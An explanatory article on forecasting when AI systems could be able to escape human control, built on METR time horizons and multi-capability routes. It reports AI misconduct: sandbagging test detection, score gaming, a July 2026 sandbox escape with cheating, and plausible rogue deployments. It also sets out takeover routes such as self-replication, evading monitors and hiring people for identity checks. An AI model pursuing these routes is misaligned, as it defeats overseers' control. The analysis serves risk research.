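# Forecasting when AI could escape human control if that takes several capabilities at once

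## Thresholds, time horizons and crossing dates

Loss-of-control forecasting aims to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to escape human control. Its best-known evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, which charts the length of software task that AI systems can complete without help. That length has grown exponentially for years. Many accounts of how people could lose control of AI require a system to have several abilities at once, such as long autonomous work, hacking and sound judgement. On those accounts, the date depends on whichever ability arrives last, so extending the software trend to some dangerous-looking level could give a date that is too early. The last ability to arrive may also be one that nobody charts as carefully as software.

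Loss of control here means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. If an AI agent deletes a company's database against orders and an engineer then shuts it down, this is not loss of control, because the engineer was able to stop the agent.

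Whether an AI escapes human control depends on what it can do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity) and where people have placed it (its opportunity). For example, a system may be able to copy itself to an outside server and keep running there, but it won't if it has no tendency to do so. If it has the tendency but runs in a sealed environment with no network connection, it can't copy itself out until someone connects it.

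These forecasts estimate when AI systems will be capable of escaping human control, not when they will escape. From that date, safety depends on the systems' good behaviour and on containment, rather than on a lack of skill. In practice, capability is hard to separate from behaviour, since testers can only infer what a system can do from what it does during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which means that a dangerous capability could go undetected.

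A threshold is the level of a capability that a forecaster considers sufficient for its role in a dangerous scenario. The crossing date is when the capability reaches that level. Nobody knows this date in advance, so a forecast should give probabilities for a range of dates, such as a 20% chance of crossing by one month and a 50% chance by a later one.

Forecasters have to argue for a threshold because no experiment sets one directly. One forecaster might say that an AI able to complete a month-long software project has the persistence an escape would require, while another might reasonably think that a week is enough or that a year is too little. Hours of work are a convenient unit for thresholds because METR measures AI systems in the same unit.

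### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It reflects task difficulty, though people often misread it as how long an AI can keep working. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner. According to METR's methodology page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

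The measurement starts with people. METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as possible. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. (A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow attempt cannot dominate it.)

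In their re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks with about four human attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate. Both the human timings and the estimates are rough. METR calculated in a March 2026 research note that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

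Next, the AI attempts the same tasks. METR connects the model to a set of tools, lets it try each task several times and has a program mark every attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. The results usually show many successes on short tasks and few on long ones, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve through them:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

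Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each AI. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For an AI with h at 40 hours and β at 1, the curve gives a one-in-three chance of success on an 80-hour task and an 80% chance on a 10-hour one.

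In 2025, time horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth of those at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, the METR note lists horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and little more than one hour at 80%. A threshold of "160 hours" is therefore incomplete without a success rate. The right rate depends on the danger. The 50% horizon may be enough for a system that can retry unnoticed, while a system that a single mistake would expose needs a much higher success rate. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

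A model's 50% time horizon describes its average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizons are also based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, so a 40-hour horizon represents less than a week of an experienced employee's work. The tasks have clear instructions and are scored automatically, and agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning and security, and METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ from these by large factors.

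### From a horizon to a date

If a horizon doubles at a steady pace, its value after m months is the present horizon × 2^(m ÷ doubling time). Set that equal to the threshold, solve for m, and the result is the extrapolation formula:

months to crossing = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present horizon)

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the current horizon. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours now, the threshold is 160 hours (about a working month) and the horizon doubles every 4 months. The ratio is 4, so the horizon must double twice, which takes 8 months.

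The formula has three inputs, and a forecaster can be wrong about each: the threshold, the present horizon and the doubling time. The table changes one assumption at a time in the example above.

| Change to the worked case | Months to crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Threshold of 80 hours | 4 |
| Threshold of 320 hours | 12 |
| True present horizon 2.3 times higher | 3.2 |
| True present horizon 2.3 times lower | 12.8 |
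| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 7.2 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 14 |
| 80% success required, with the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% one | 17.3 |

If the estimate of the threshold or the present horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the crossing date moves by one doubling time, here 4 months, whether the threshold is near or far. Reasonable people can easily differ by a factor of two or four over a threshold, but that moves the date by only 4 or 8 months. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally, so it matters little when the threshold is close and a great deal when it is ten doublings away.

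The present horizon is the less certain of the two measured inputs. METR estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes it uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the minority of tasks whose statements and solutions are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final numbers. It found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is the figure in the table.

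The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This makes sense, because an error that inflates every horizon by the same proportion doesn't change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test one possible bias. If METR's stronger engineers tended to take the harder tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong.

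All of this concerns the past doubling time, but the formula needs the doubling time that will hold until the crossing, which no re-analysis can supply. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That is a good reason to start from a constant doubling time, but it doesn't guarantee that the doubling time will stay constant. Bengio and colleagues consider three courses plausible up to 2030: progress could slow or level off, for instance for lack of data or energy; continue at recent rates; or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

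Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and compared this with the time it takes people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time. Elsewhere it rises fairly steadily each time the human time doubles. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Today's horizons lie well above the flat stretch, which is mildly reassuring for present forecasts. But no task in METR's suite was longer than 30 hours when the March note appeared, so forecasts for a 160-hour threshold have to assume that the steady relation continues.

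In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, gives an example of how quickly an extrapolation can go wrong. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

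Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, the formula would have put that level almost nine months after the five-hour model, but Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after it. Some of the difference may be noise. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers anything from almost no progress to more than three doublings, and Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally.

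Cotra's forecast also has the right form because it gives a range of horizons for one date. A crossing-date forecast does the reverse, giving a range of dates for one horizon. That range can be wide. If the threshold in the worked case is between 80 and 320 hours, the present horizon between 20 and 80 hours, and the doubling time between 3 and 6 months, the crossing could have already happened or be as much as two years away. Both extremes are unlikely, because each requires all the errors to shift the date in the same direction, but a forecast of "8 months" alone leaves out this uncertainty.

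### The software trend in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's fourth-quarter update, was published on 20 November 2026. It evaluates public models on abilities that bear on the automation of AI research. According to second-hand accounts, the update estimates that the time horizon on software tasks is about 40 hours, or one working week, and doubles every 3.6 months, compared with METR's 2025 estimate of about seven months.

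The reported pace fits the earlier measurements reasonably well. METR posted its result for the five-hour model, Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025. Going from five hours to 40 by November means three doublings in eleven months, or a little under four months each. Forty hours is also the top of the range Cotra had given for the end of the year.

Estimates of the current time horizon are less reliable than estimates of how fast it is growing. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is far short of a working week. The full title of the November update also states that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR publishes horizons only for public models, so a developer may have a system past a given threshold some time before the trend shows it.

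With a 40-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the formula gives 7.2 months until the horizon reaches 160 hours at 50% success, which is late June 2027 counting from the day of the update. For a forecaster who thinks a horizon of one working week on software tasks is enough, the crossing date has already passed. The date moves to about March 2028 if the forecaster requires 80% success at 160 hours, assuming the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% horizon.

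## Whether loss of control needs several capabilities at once

The claim that loss of control needs several capabilities at once has three premises. First, an AI system cannot escape human control if it lacks any one of certain capabilities. Second, the system must reach a threshold in each of them, however strong it is in the others. Third, a single system must have them all at the same time. If all three hold, there is only one date to forecast, when the last of these capabilities reaches its threshold.

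Each premise faces a serious objection and holds only in a weaker form. The objections are easier to judge if we distinguish three terms. A capability is necessary for a route, meaning one way loss of control could happen, if the route fails without it. A set of capabilities is sufficient if a system with the whole set could complete the route, given the tendency and the opportunity. A capability is merely helpful if it makes success likelier or faster but the route can succeed without it. For example, persuasion is necessary for a system that can escape only by persuading an engineer to release it, but merely helpful for one that can escape through a software flaw.

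If every capability on a forecaster's list is necessary but the list may be incomplete, the route to escape cannot open before the latest crossing date on the list, and it may open later. If the list is sufficient but may include capabilities that are only helpful, the route opens by that date at the latest, and it may open sooner. The latest date on the list is the joint date only if the list is sufficient and every capability on it is necessary.

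### The published lists

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) drew up an early list, still used in later work, of nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. The list includes weapons acquisition because they wrote it for extreme risks in general, including deliberate misuse by people. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of the nine, and left the question of which combinations are most dangerous to further research.

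In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues give a non-exhaustive list of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. They say experts do not agree on exactly what combination or level of capabilities a system would need. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement, has a third list. The table compares the three lists.

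| Capability | Shevlane and colleagues | *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and acting autonomously | yes | yes | yes |
| Persuasion | yes | yes | yes |
| Evading oversight | within other entries | yes | yes |
| Deception | yes | no | yes |
| Situational awareness | yes | no | yes |
| Self-replication | yes | no | yes |
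| Cyberattack | yes | yes | in the text only |
| AI research and development | yes | yes | no |
| Gaining money or computing power | within self-proliferation | yes | no |
| Theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want) | no | no | yes |
| Political strategy | yes | no | no |
| Weapons acquisition | yes | no | no |

Only autonomous planning and persuasion have their own entries on all three lists. Some entries also cover more than others. Self-proliferation, as Shevlane and colleagues describe it, includes breaking out of a local environment, evading monitoring, earning money, buying cloud computing with it and running many other AI systems. A forecaster would need to estimate separately when AI will cross the threshold for each of these abilities, and the dates could be far apart.

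Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, took eight properties from published threat models and described them as necessary for loss of control. Three of these are tendencies rather than abilities: self-preservation, reward hacking (gaming the score) and goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from training). These tendencies belong in a forecast of whether a system would try to escape, not in a forecast of when a system will have all the necessary capabilities at once. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged the overall evidence "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the studies' quality, not a probability. They did not model how the eight properties combine.

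In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which capabilities are necessary for loss of control, which skills make up each one, or what level is critical. For example, researchers who agree that autonomous replication matters still disagree on whether a system must be able to copy itself for that danger to arise. Stix and colleagues considered this too unsettled for policymakers to act on, and instead recommended limiting what people allow AI systems to do.

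### Different routes need different abilities

TakeOverBench assigns capabilities to particular routes. Two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched the website in January 2026 to track benchmark results for the capabilities on Shevlane and colleagues' list. TakeOverBench has four scenarios in which AI takes over, each with its own set of required capabilities:

- Takeover with weapons of mass destruction needs seven capabilities, among them situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and self-proliferation.
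- Takeover by persuasion and manipulation needs six, among them the same four.
- Takeover by collusion between AI systems in powerful positions needs long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy.
- Takeover by self-improvement needs only AI development.

No capability appears in all four sets. Persuasion is in every list in the table above, but it is missing from the collusion and self-improvement sets. If the sets are right, no particular capability is necessary for loss of control, and the self-improvement scenario needs only one.

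The sets of capabilities are weaker evidence than they look. The campaigners claim that takeover requires these capabilities and, on scenario pages such as TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving*, that it becomes possible once AIs have them. They cite books and papers in support, some of them decades old, and no experiment could easily test either claim. They acknowledge that experts may disagree about the scenarios. Both groups also campaign on the danger of takeover, and a short list of required capabilities makes that danger look closer.

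The summary of the self-improvement scenario describes repeated self-improvement that leads to capabilities for autonomy, acquiring resources and gaining influence. AI development ability is therefore enough to start the process, but the system must gain the other abilities along the way before it can take over. A forecaster who assumes the danger begins at the AI development threshold will be too early by however long the improvement takes, which could be weeks or years depending on how much AI research speeds up the other abilities. AI development itself also seems to depend on other abilities. Shevlane and colleagues define it as including building new AI systems from scratch, which is hard to imagine without long-horizon planning.

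Passive loss of control, which involves no escape, is a better counterexample. Bengio and colleagues use the term for cases where people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back. The systems need to be good enough for people to rely on them, but they need no skill at hacking or deception. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about catastrophe in general in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They name a combination of properties that matters when an AI system acts on its own, but warn that the combination is not required in every case and does not guarantee catastrophe. People who misuse a system can do severe harm even if the system has little autonomy.

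Existing loss-of-control scenarios also vary. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Those 12 fell into seven categories of outcome, from a cybersecurity incident to human extinction. One list of capabilities is unlikely to fit them all, so a forecaster needs a separate list of indispensable capabilities for each route.

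### Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another

A system just below a fixed threshold for one capability may still be unsafe if it is far above the thresholds for others. For example, a system that is poor at deceiving a monitor might be good enough at hacking to switch the monitor off. Stix and colleagues found that companies usually set thresholds one capability at a time, without assessing combinations such as one capability at x% of its critical level and another at y%.

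The thresholds that Stix and colleagues compared are also hard to combine because they are defined in different terms. Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI development compared with historical rates. Neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control.

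Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined the parts differently in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 AI models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. A zero on any of them makes the product zero, so all three are necessary. Above zero, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give the same product as two scores of 0.6.

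They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases, such as one in which an agent without access to a database could trick another agent into handing over its login token. The combined score predicted average failure rates well across the 13 models (correlation 0.84), but the correlation was weaker across individual scenarios (0.57). These results support considering the three factors together, but they don't establish that multiplying them is the right rule. A case counted as a failure only if the agent both achieved the harmful aim and got past the monitor, so the test already assumed that evasion was necessary. In some cases the instructions also pushed the agent towards the harmful act.

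A forecast could change a great deal if strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a route to escape needs both hacking and planning. Hacking is at a time horizon of 160 hours and doubles every 4 months, while planning is at 20 hours and doubles every 8 months. If both must reach 160 hours, the route opens in month 24, after planning has doubled three times. If only the product of the two horizons must reach 160 × 160, the route opens 16 months earlier, in month 8, when hacking is at 640 hours and planning at 40. If planning must also reach at least 80 hours, the route opens in month 16.

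The product rule here is only an illustration, and there is a good argument that strength in some capabilities can't fully make up for weakness in another. Many escapes would consist of steps that must all succeed, and the chance of success at a step cannot exceed 100%. If a system has a 95% chance at each of two steps and a 20% chance at a third, it completes all three about 18% of the time. Perfecting the two strong steps raises this only to 20%. The chance of completing the whole route can't exceed the chance at the weakest step, which is close to what a threshold implies.

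Repeated attempts can raise the cap. A system with a 20% chance of success on each attempt at the weak step would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But it gets ten attempts only if nobody notices the first nine, so relying on repetition requires evading oversight.

Strength in one ability therefore makes up for weakness in another best when both do the same job, and poorly when they do successive jobs. When two abilities do the same job, a forecaster can count a separate route for each. If a system can either deceive a monitor or disable it, one route needs deception and the other needs hacking, and each has its own thresholds. Where both abilities contribute a little, a forecaster should give a range of thresholds instead of a single level. Bengio and colleagues add that capabilities may interact in ways that nobody yet understands well, which would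 make it hard to tell when a system has crossed a threshold even if experts had agreed on it.

### Thresholds move with defences

How much skill a system needs to escape also depends on the people and software trying to stop it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno uses the term "gate" for the threshold beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor reaches the gate by climbing a ladder of skills and resources. The same model can be dangerous in the hands of a well-equipped laboratory and nearly harmless in those of a novice, because the laboratory already has most of the skills and resources it needs.

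Defenders can use AI to raise the level of hacking skill an AI system would need to escape human control. CSIS gives the example of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. If patching keeps up with attacks, a level of skill that would have been enough one year may not be enough the next. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a gap between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and institutions can control. They stress that neither side of the gap has an agreed measure, so it is a concept that can't yet be quantified.

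For a single ability measured by a time horizon, the effect is easy to work out. The previous section's worked example had two doublings left at 4 months each, so the crossing was 8 months away. If better defences double the threshold every 12 months, the formula becomes

months to crossing = doublings left ÷ (1 ÷ doubling time of the horizon − 1 ÷ doubling time of the threshold)

and gives 2 ÷ (1/4 − 1/12), or 12 months. If the threshold doubled every 4 months too, the system would never reach it.

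Thresholds can also fall when people give a system more access. Stix and colleagues point to the setting in which people deploy it, the tools and resources they connect it to, and the actions they authorise it to take. An agent that already has permission to rent servers doesn't need to steal access to them. They expect economic and strategic pressure to widen such permissions as AI systems become more useful. In the same example, if wider access halved the threshold every 12 months, the crossing would come after 6 months instead of 8.

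An incident in July 2026 suggests that forecasters who assume containment works as designed may set the capability threshold for escape too high. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as summarised by CSIS, models in an internal cybersecurity test exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out of their isolated environment. They then compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS does not describe any model that kept running beyond the companies' reach, so this was not loss of control in the sense used here.

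Forecasters still need thresholds despite this objection, but each threshold is itself a forecast, tied to a date and a level of defence. A forecaster who estimates what a system would need to escape today, and then asks when AI will reach that level, is assuming that defences and permissions won't change.

### Other AI systems and people can supply a missing ability

Shevlane and colleagues noted that a model need not have every dangerous capability itself, because the user could supply a missing one or the model could outsource it to hired workers or other AI systems. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind develop this idea in *Distributional AGI Safety*, arguing that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not general individually. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, a second finds the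 company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the analysis.

People could also supply abilities that an AI system lacks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, a key step in self-replication. A system could hire someone to pass such a check, perhaps without that person knowing who the employer was. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of AI agents could hand narrow expert or physical tasks to people while still setting the objectives.

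But the members of a group must also be able to coordinate, which a lone system doesn't need to do. Tomašev and colleagues call communication and coordination a fundamental prerequisite. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of teams of AI agents, treats coordination as a separate capability from skill at the tasks themselves. In the model, a team can have a combination of skills that no single member has. The paper also cites OpenAI researchers who found that agents trained together easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the labour.

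Suppose system X will cross the hacking threshold in month 4 and the planning threshold in month 18, while system Y will cross the planning threshold in month 6 and the hacking threshold in month 15. Alone, X has both abilities in month 18 and Y in month 15. Together they have both by month 6, but if they can't coordinate well enough until month 12, the pair isn't ready until then. If they can't coordinate well enough until after month 15, working together doesn't make the date any earlier, because Y already has both abilities by then.

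Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of the same model may be less likely to work against each other. But copies share the same weaknesses, so they add speed and numbers without adding a missing skill. Different models bring different skills but have to find each other, agree on an aim and hide their communication. A person who knowingly supplies the missing skill may also report the system, so the system would need deception, persuasion or a willing accomplice in place of that skill.

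Current systems may already be able to take the early steps as a group. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, it concluded that agents working inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running on their own without anyone knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. That is well short of loss of control if the company can find the agents and shut them down. Still, forecasters should not assume that one model needs every capability. A group of systems and people could have the necessary capabilities between them, though they would also need to be able to coordinate.

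### The danger date is the earliest joint date

After these corrections, each route has its own list of necessary capabilities, with thresholds that depend on defences, and a group may meet them between its members. A route opens only when its last requirement is in place, so its joint date is the latest of its crossing dates. Loss of control becomes possible as soon as any one route is open. Its date is therefore the earliest of the joint dates:

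danger date = earliest, over all routes, of (latest crossing date among the capabilities that the route requires)

Suppose route 1 needs three abilities, expected in months 8, 10 and 32, and route 2 needs two, expected in months 8 and 20. (The next section shows how to derive such dates from time horizons.) Route 2 opens first, so the danger begins in month 20. A forecaster who looked only at the first ability to arrive would say month 8, and one who required every ability from both routes would say month 32, a year after the danger began.

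Adding a requirement to a route can only delay it or leave its date unchanged. If route 2 also needs an ability due in month 15, nothing changes, because the route already could not open before month 20. If the extra ability is due in month 25, the danger date moves to month 25. Adding a route can only make the danger date earlier or leave it unchanged. A third route that opens in month 26 has no effect, but one that opens in month 14 moves the danger date to month 14.

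A forecast can be too early if it leaves out a necessary capability, and too late if it leaves out a route to escape. A sceptic who names another required capability weakens the forecast only if AI would gain it after the others on that route, and if no other route avoids it. Someone who proposes a new route has to show that it would open before those already listed.

The rule also shows how long a defence could delay the danger date. If defenders could block route 2 entirely, the date would move only from month 20 to month 32, because route 1 would still open then. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that, in general, closing one pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, but its effect on overall risk is unclear until someone has examined the alternatives. An ability that both routes need is a better target. If defenders could delay it from month 8 to month 40, neither route would open before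 month 40.

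## How the lagging capability sets the date

Months 8, 10 and 32 for route 1 come from applying the extrapolation formula to each capability separately. In this illustrative example, capability A is software work, B is hacking, and C is work that needs judgement, such as deciding which of several half-finished plans to drop.

| Capability | Horizon now | Threshold | Doubling time | Doublings left | Crossing date |
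|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: software | 40 hours | 160 hours | 4 months | 2 | month 8 |
| B: hacking | 10 hours | 40 hours | 5 months | 2 | month 10 |
| C: judgement | 0.5 hours | 8 hours | 8 months | 4 | month 32 |

The route needs all three, so its joint date is the latest of the crossing dates:

joint date = latest of (month 8, month 10, month 32) = month 32

C is the lagging capability. At about month 17, the average of the three dates, the system still can't complete the route because it can handle only about two hours of work that needs judgement, a quarter of what the route requires. This example uses single months to show the mechanism more clearly. Real crossing dates are ranges, and the joint date also depends on how wide those ranges are and whether the dates tend to move together.

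### Only the lagging capability moves the date

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | A crosses | B crosses | C crosses | Joint date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | 32 | 32 |
| A doubles every 2 months | 4 | 10 | 32 | 32 |
| A's threshold doubles to 320 hours | 12 | 10 | 32 | 32 |
| B doubles every 10 months | 8 | 20 | 32 | 32 |
| C's threshold doubles to 16 hours | 8 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
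| C's threshold halves to 4 hours | 8 | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| C doubles every 6 months | 8 | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| C doubles every 2 months | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Even if a model had twice the expected software horizon, the joint date would still be month 32, unless the better software skills also sped up progress in judgement. Doubling A's threshold would also leave the date unchanged, but doubling C's would delay it by 8 months.

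Project managers call this spare time slack. A has 24 months of slack and B has 22, so either could arrive that much later without delaying the route. A's threshold would have to exceed 10,000 hours to delay the joint date. C has no slack, so each month sooner or later that it crosses its threshold moves the joint date by a month, until C crosses before B. In the last row of the table, C crosses in month 8, B becomes the lagging capability, and speeding up C further has no effect on the joint date.

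The same holds for measurement errors. If C's present horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3 (the figure ErnestScribbler's re-analysis gave for METR's software horizons), the joint date could be anywhere from month 22 to month 42. The same error in A moves A's crossing date by 5 months but doesn't change the joint date. A forecaster with one more week should therefore spend it on C, even though the data on software are far better.

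Which capability lags also matters to anyone trying to delay an escape. A one-year halt to progress in software skills would move A's crossing date to month 20 but leave the joint date on this route unchanged, while the same halt in judgement would move the joint date to month 44. The software halt might still help if another route needs software skills but not judgement, so a defender has to know which capability lags on each route.

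### The other abilities are far past their thresholds by then

By month 32, A has doubled eight times and stands at 10,240 hours, which is more than five years of one person's work and 64 times its threshold. B stands at about 840 hours, 21 times its threshold. C has only just reached its threshold, so the first system able to complete this route would be barely good enough at judgement and far better than it needs to be at everything else.

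Eight doublings is a long way to extrapolate, and the software trend could easily slow before then. But the conclusion would hold even if A levelled off at 1,000 hours instead of reaching 10,000, because A would still be at six times its threshold when C arrived.

Hundreds of hours of hacking skill may make up for some of the weakness in judgement, since the system can succeed with clumsier plans. If that halves C's threshold to 4 hours, the route opens in month 24.

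A long lag gives people time to study the other abilities before the set is complete. In the example they have 22 months, from month 10 to month 32, when AI systems can write software and hack well enough for the route but their judgement isn't yet good enough. However, the systems they study early on will be much weaker than those that complete the set. In month 12, B is about 53 hours, and a defence tested at that level may not hold when B reaches 840 hours.

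A forecaster therefore can't tell from the joint date alone how dangerous the system will be when it arrives. If another route's abilities arrived in months 30, 31 and 32, its joint date would be the same. But its first capable system would be only just past each threshold, so a modest improvement in defences might stop it.

### The weakest ability today may not be the last to arrive

C is clearly the lagging capability because it has the shortest horizon and the slowest growth. Other cases are less obvious. Suppose capability D has a horizon of 20 minutes, which must reach 8 hours and doubles every 2 months, while capability E has a horizon of 10 hours, which must reach 40 hours and doubles every year.

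E is the lagging capability, even though D is much weaker today. D's horizon is a thirtieth of E's. D is at 4% of its threshold and has 4.6 doublings to go, while E is at 25% and has two to go. But D doubles much faster, so it crosses its threshold in about 9 months, while E needs 24.

The time until an ability crosses its threshold is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time. A chart of how close each ability is to its threshold today shows only the doublings left. D looks furthest behind on that chart, so anyone who relied on it would expect the danger to begin when D crosses in month 9, which is 15 months too early.

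The doubling time is also often the hardest number to estimate, because it requires several measurements over time, while a present level requires only one. If D doubled every 6 months instead of every 2, it would cross its threshold in about month 27 and become the lagging capability. Forecasters should therefore expect to be unsure which capability will arrive last and when.

### Why smooth progress can look sudden

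All three abilities improve smoothly in the example, but the route is closed in month 31 and open in month 32. Real thresholds are less sharp, so a system slightly below one would sometimes succeed and one slightly above it would sometimes fail. Even with gradual thresholds, the chance of completing a route that needs several abilities can rise steeply.

Suppose a route has five steps, each needing a different ability, and success at one step doesn't change the odds of success at the next. The chance of completing the route is then the product of the five chances. With a 50% chance at each step, that is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With 90% at each step, it is 59%. The table also shows a route of 32 steps, the length of a real test described below.

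| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing 5 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | practically zero |
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% |

METR's success curve gives a rough estimate of how long the rise from 3% to 59% would take. With β at 1, the chance of success on a task rises from 50% to 90% as the horizon grows from the length of the task to nine times that length. That takes 3.2 doublings, or about 13 months at 4 months each. A single ability would need 22 months to climb from 3% to 59%. Requiring five abilities therefore makes the rise steeper, but in this case it still takes about a year.

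Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the steps are independent, which could be wrong. If the same weakness causes the failures at every step, a system that gets past one step will probably get past them all, and its chance of completing the route stays close to its chance at a single step. Multiplying then underestimates that chance and overestimates how steeply it rises.

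The other assumption is that a single failure ends the attempt. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this kind of calculation in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Marcus objected that the book's takeover story combines many unlikely events, so the story as a whole must be very unlikely. The blogger thezvi replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the AI in the story tries several paths, keeps backup options and expects many of its moves to fail.

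The reply's arithmetic is correct. If a system has two independent ways to get through each of the five steps, and each way has a 50% chance of working, it has a 75% chance of getting through any one step and a 24% chance of completing the route, about eight times the 3% above. But backups, like repeated attempts, help only if nobody notices the failures.

### Tests that chain many steps together

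The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on simulated attacks that require many steps in a row. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives results for two of them. One is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The Anthropic model was also the first to complete the other simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts.

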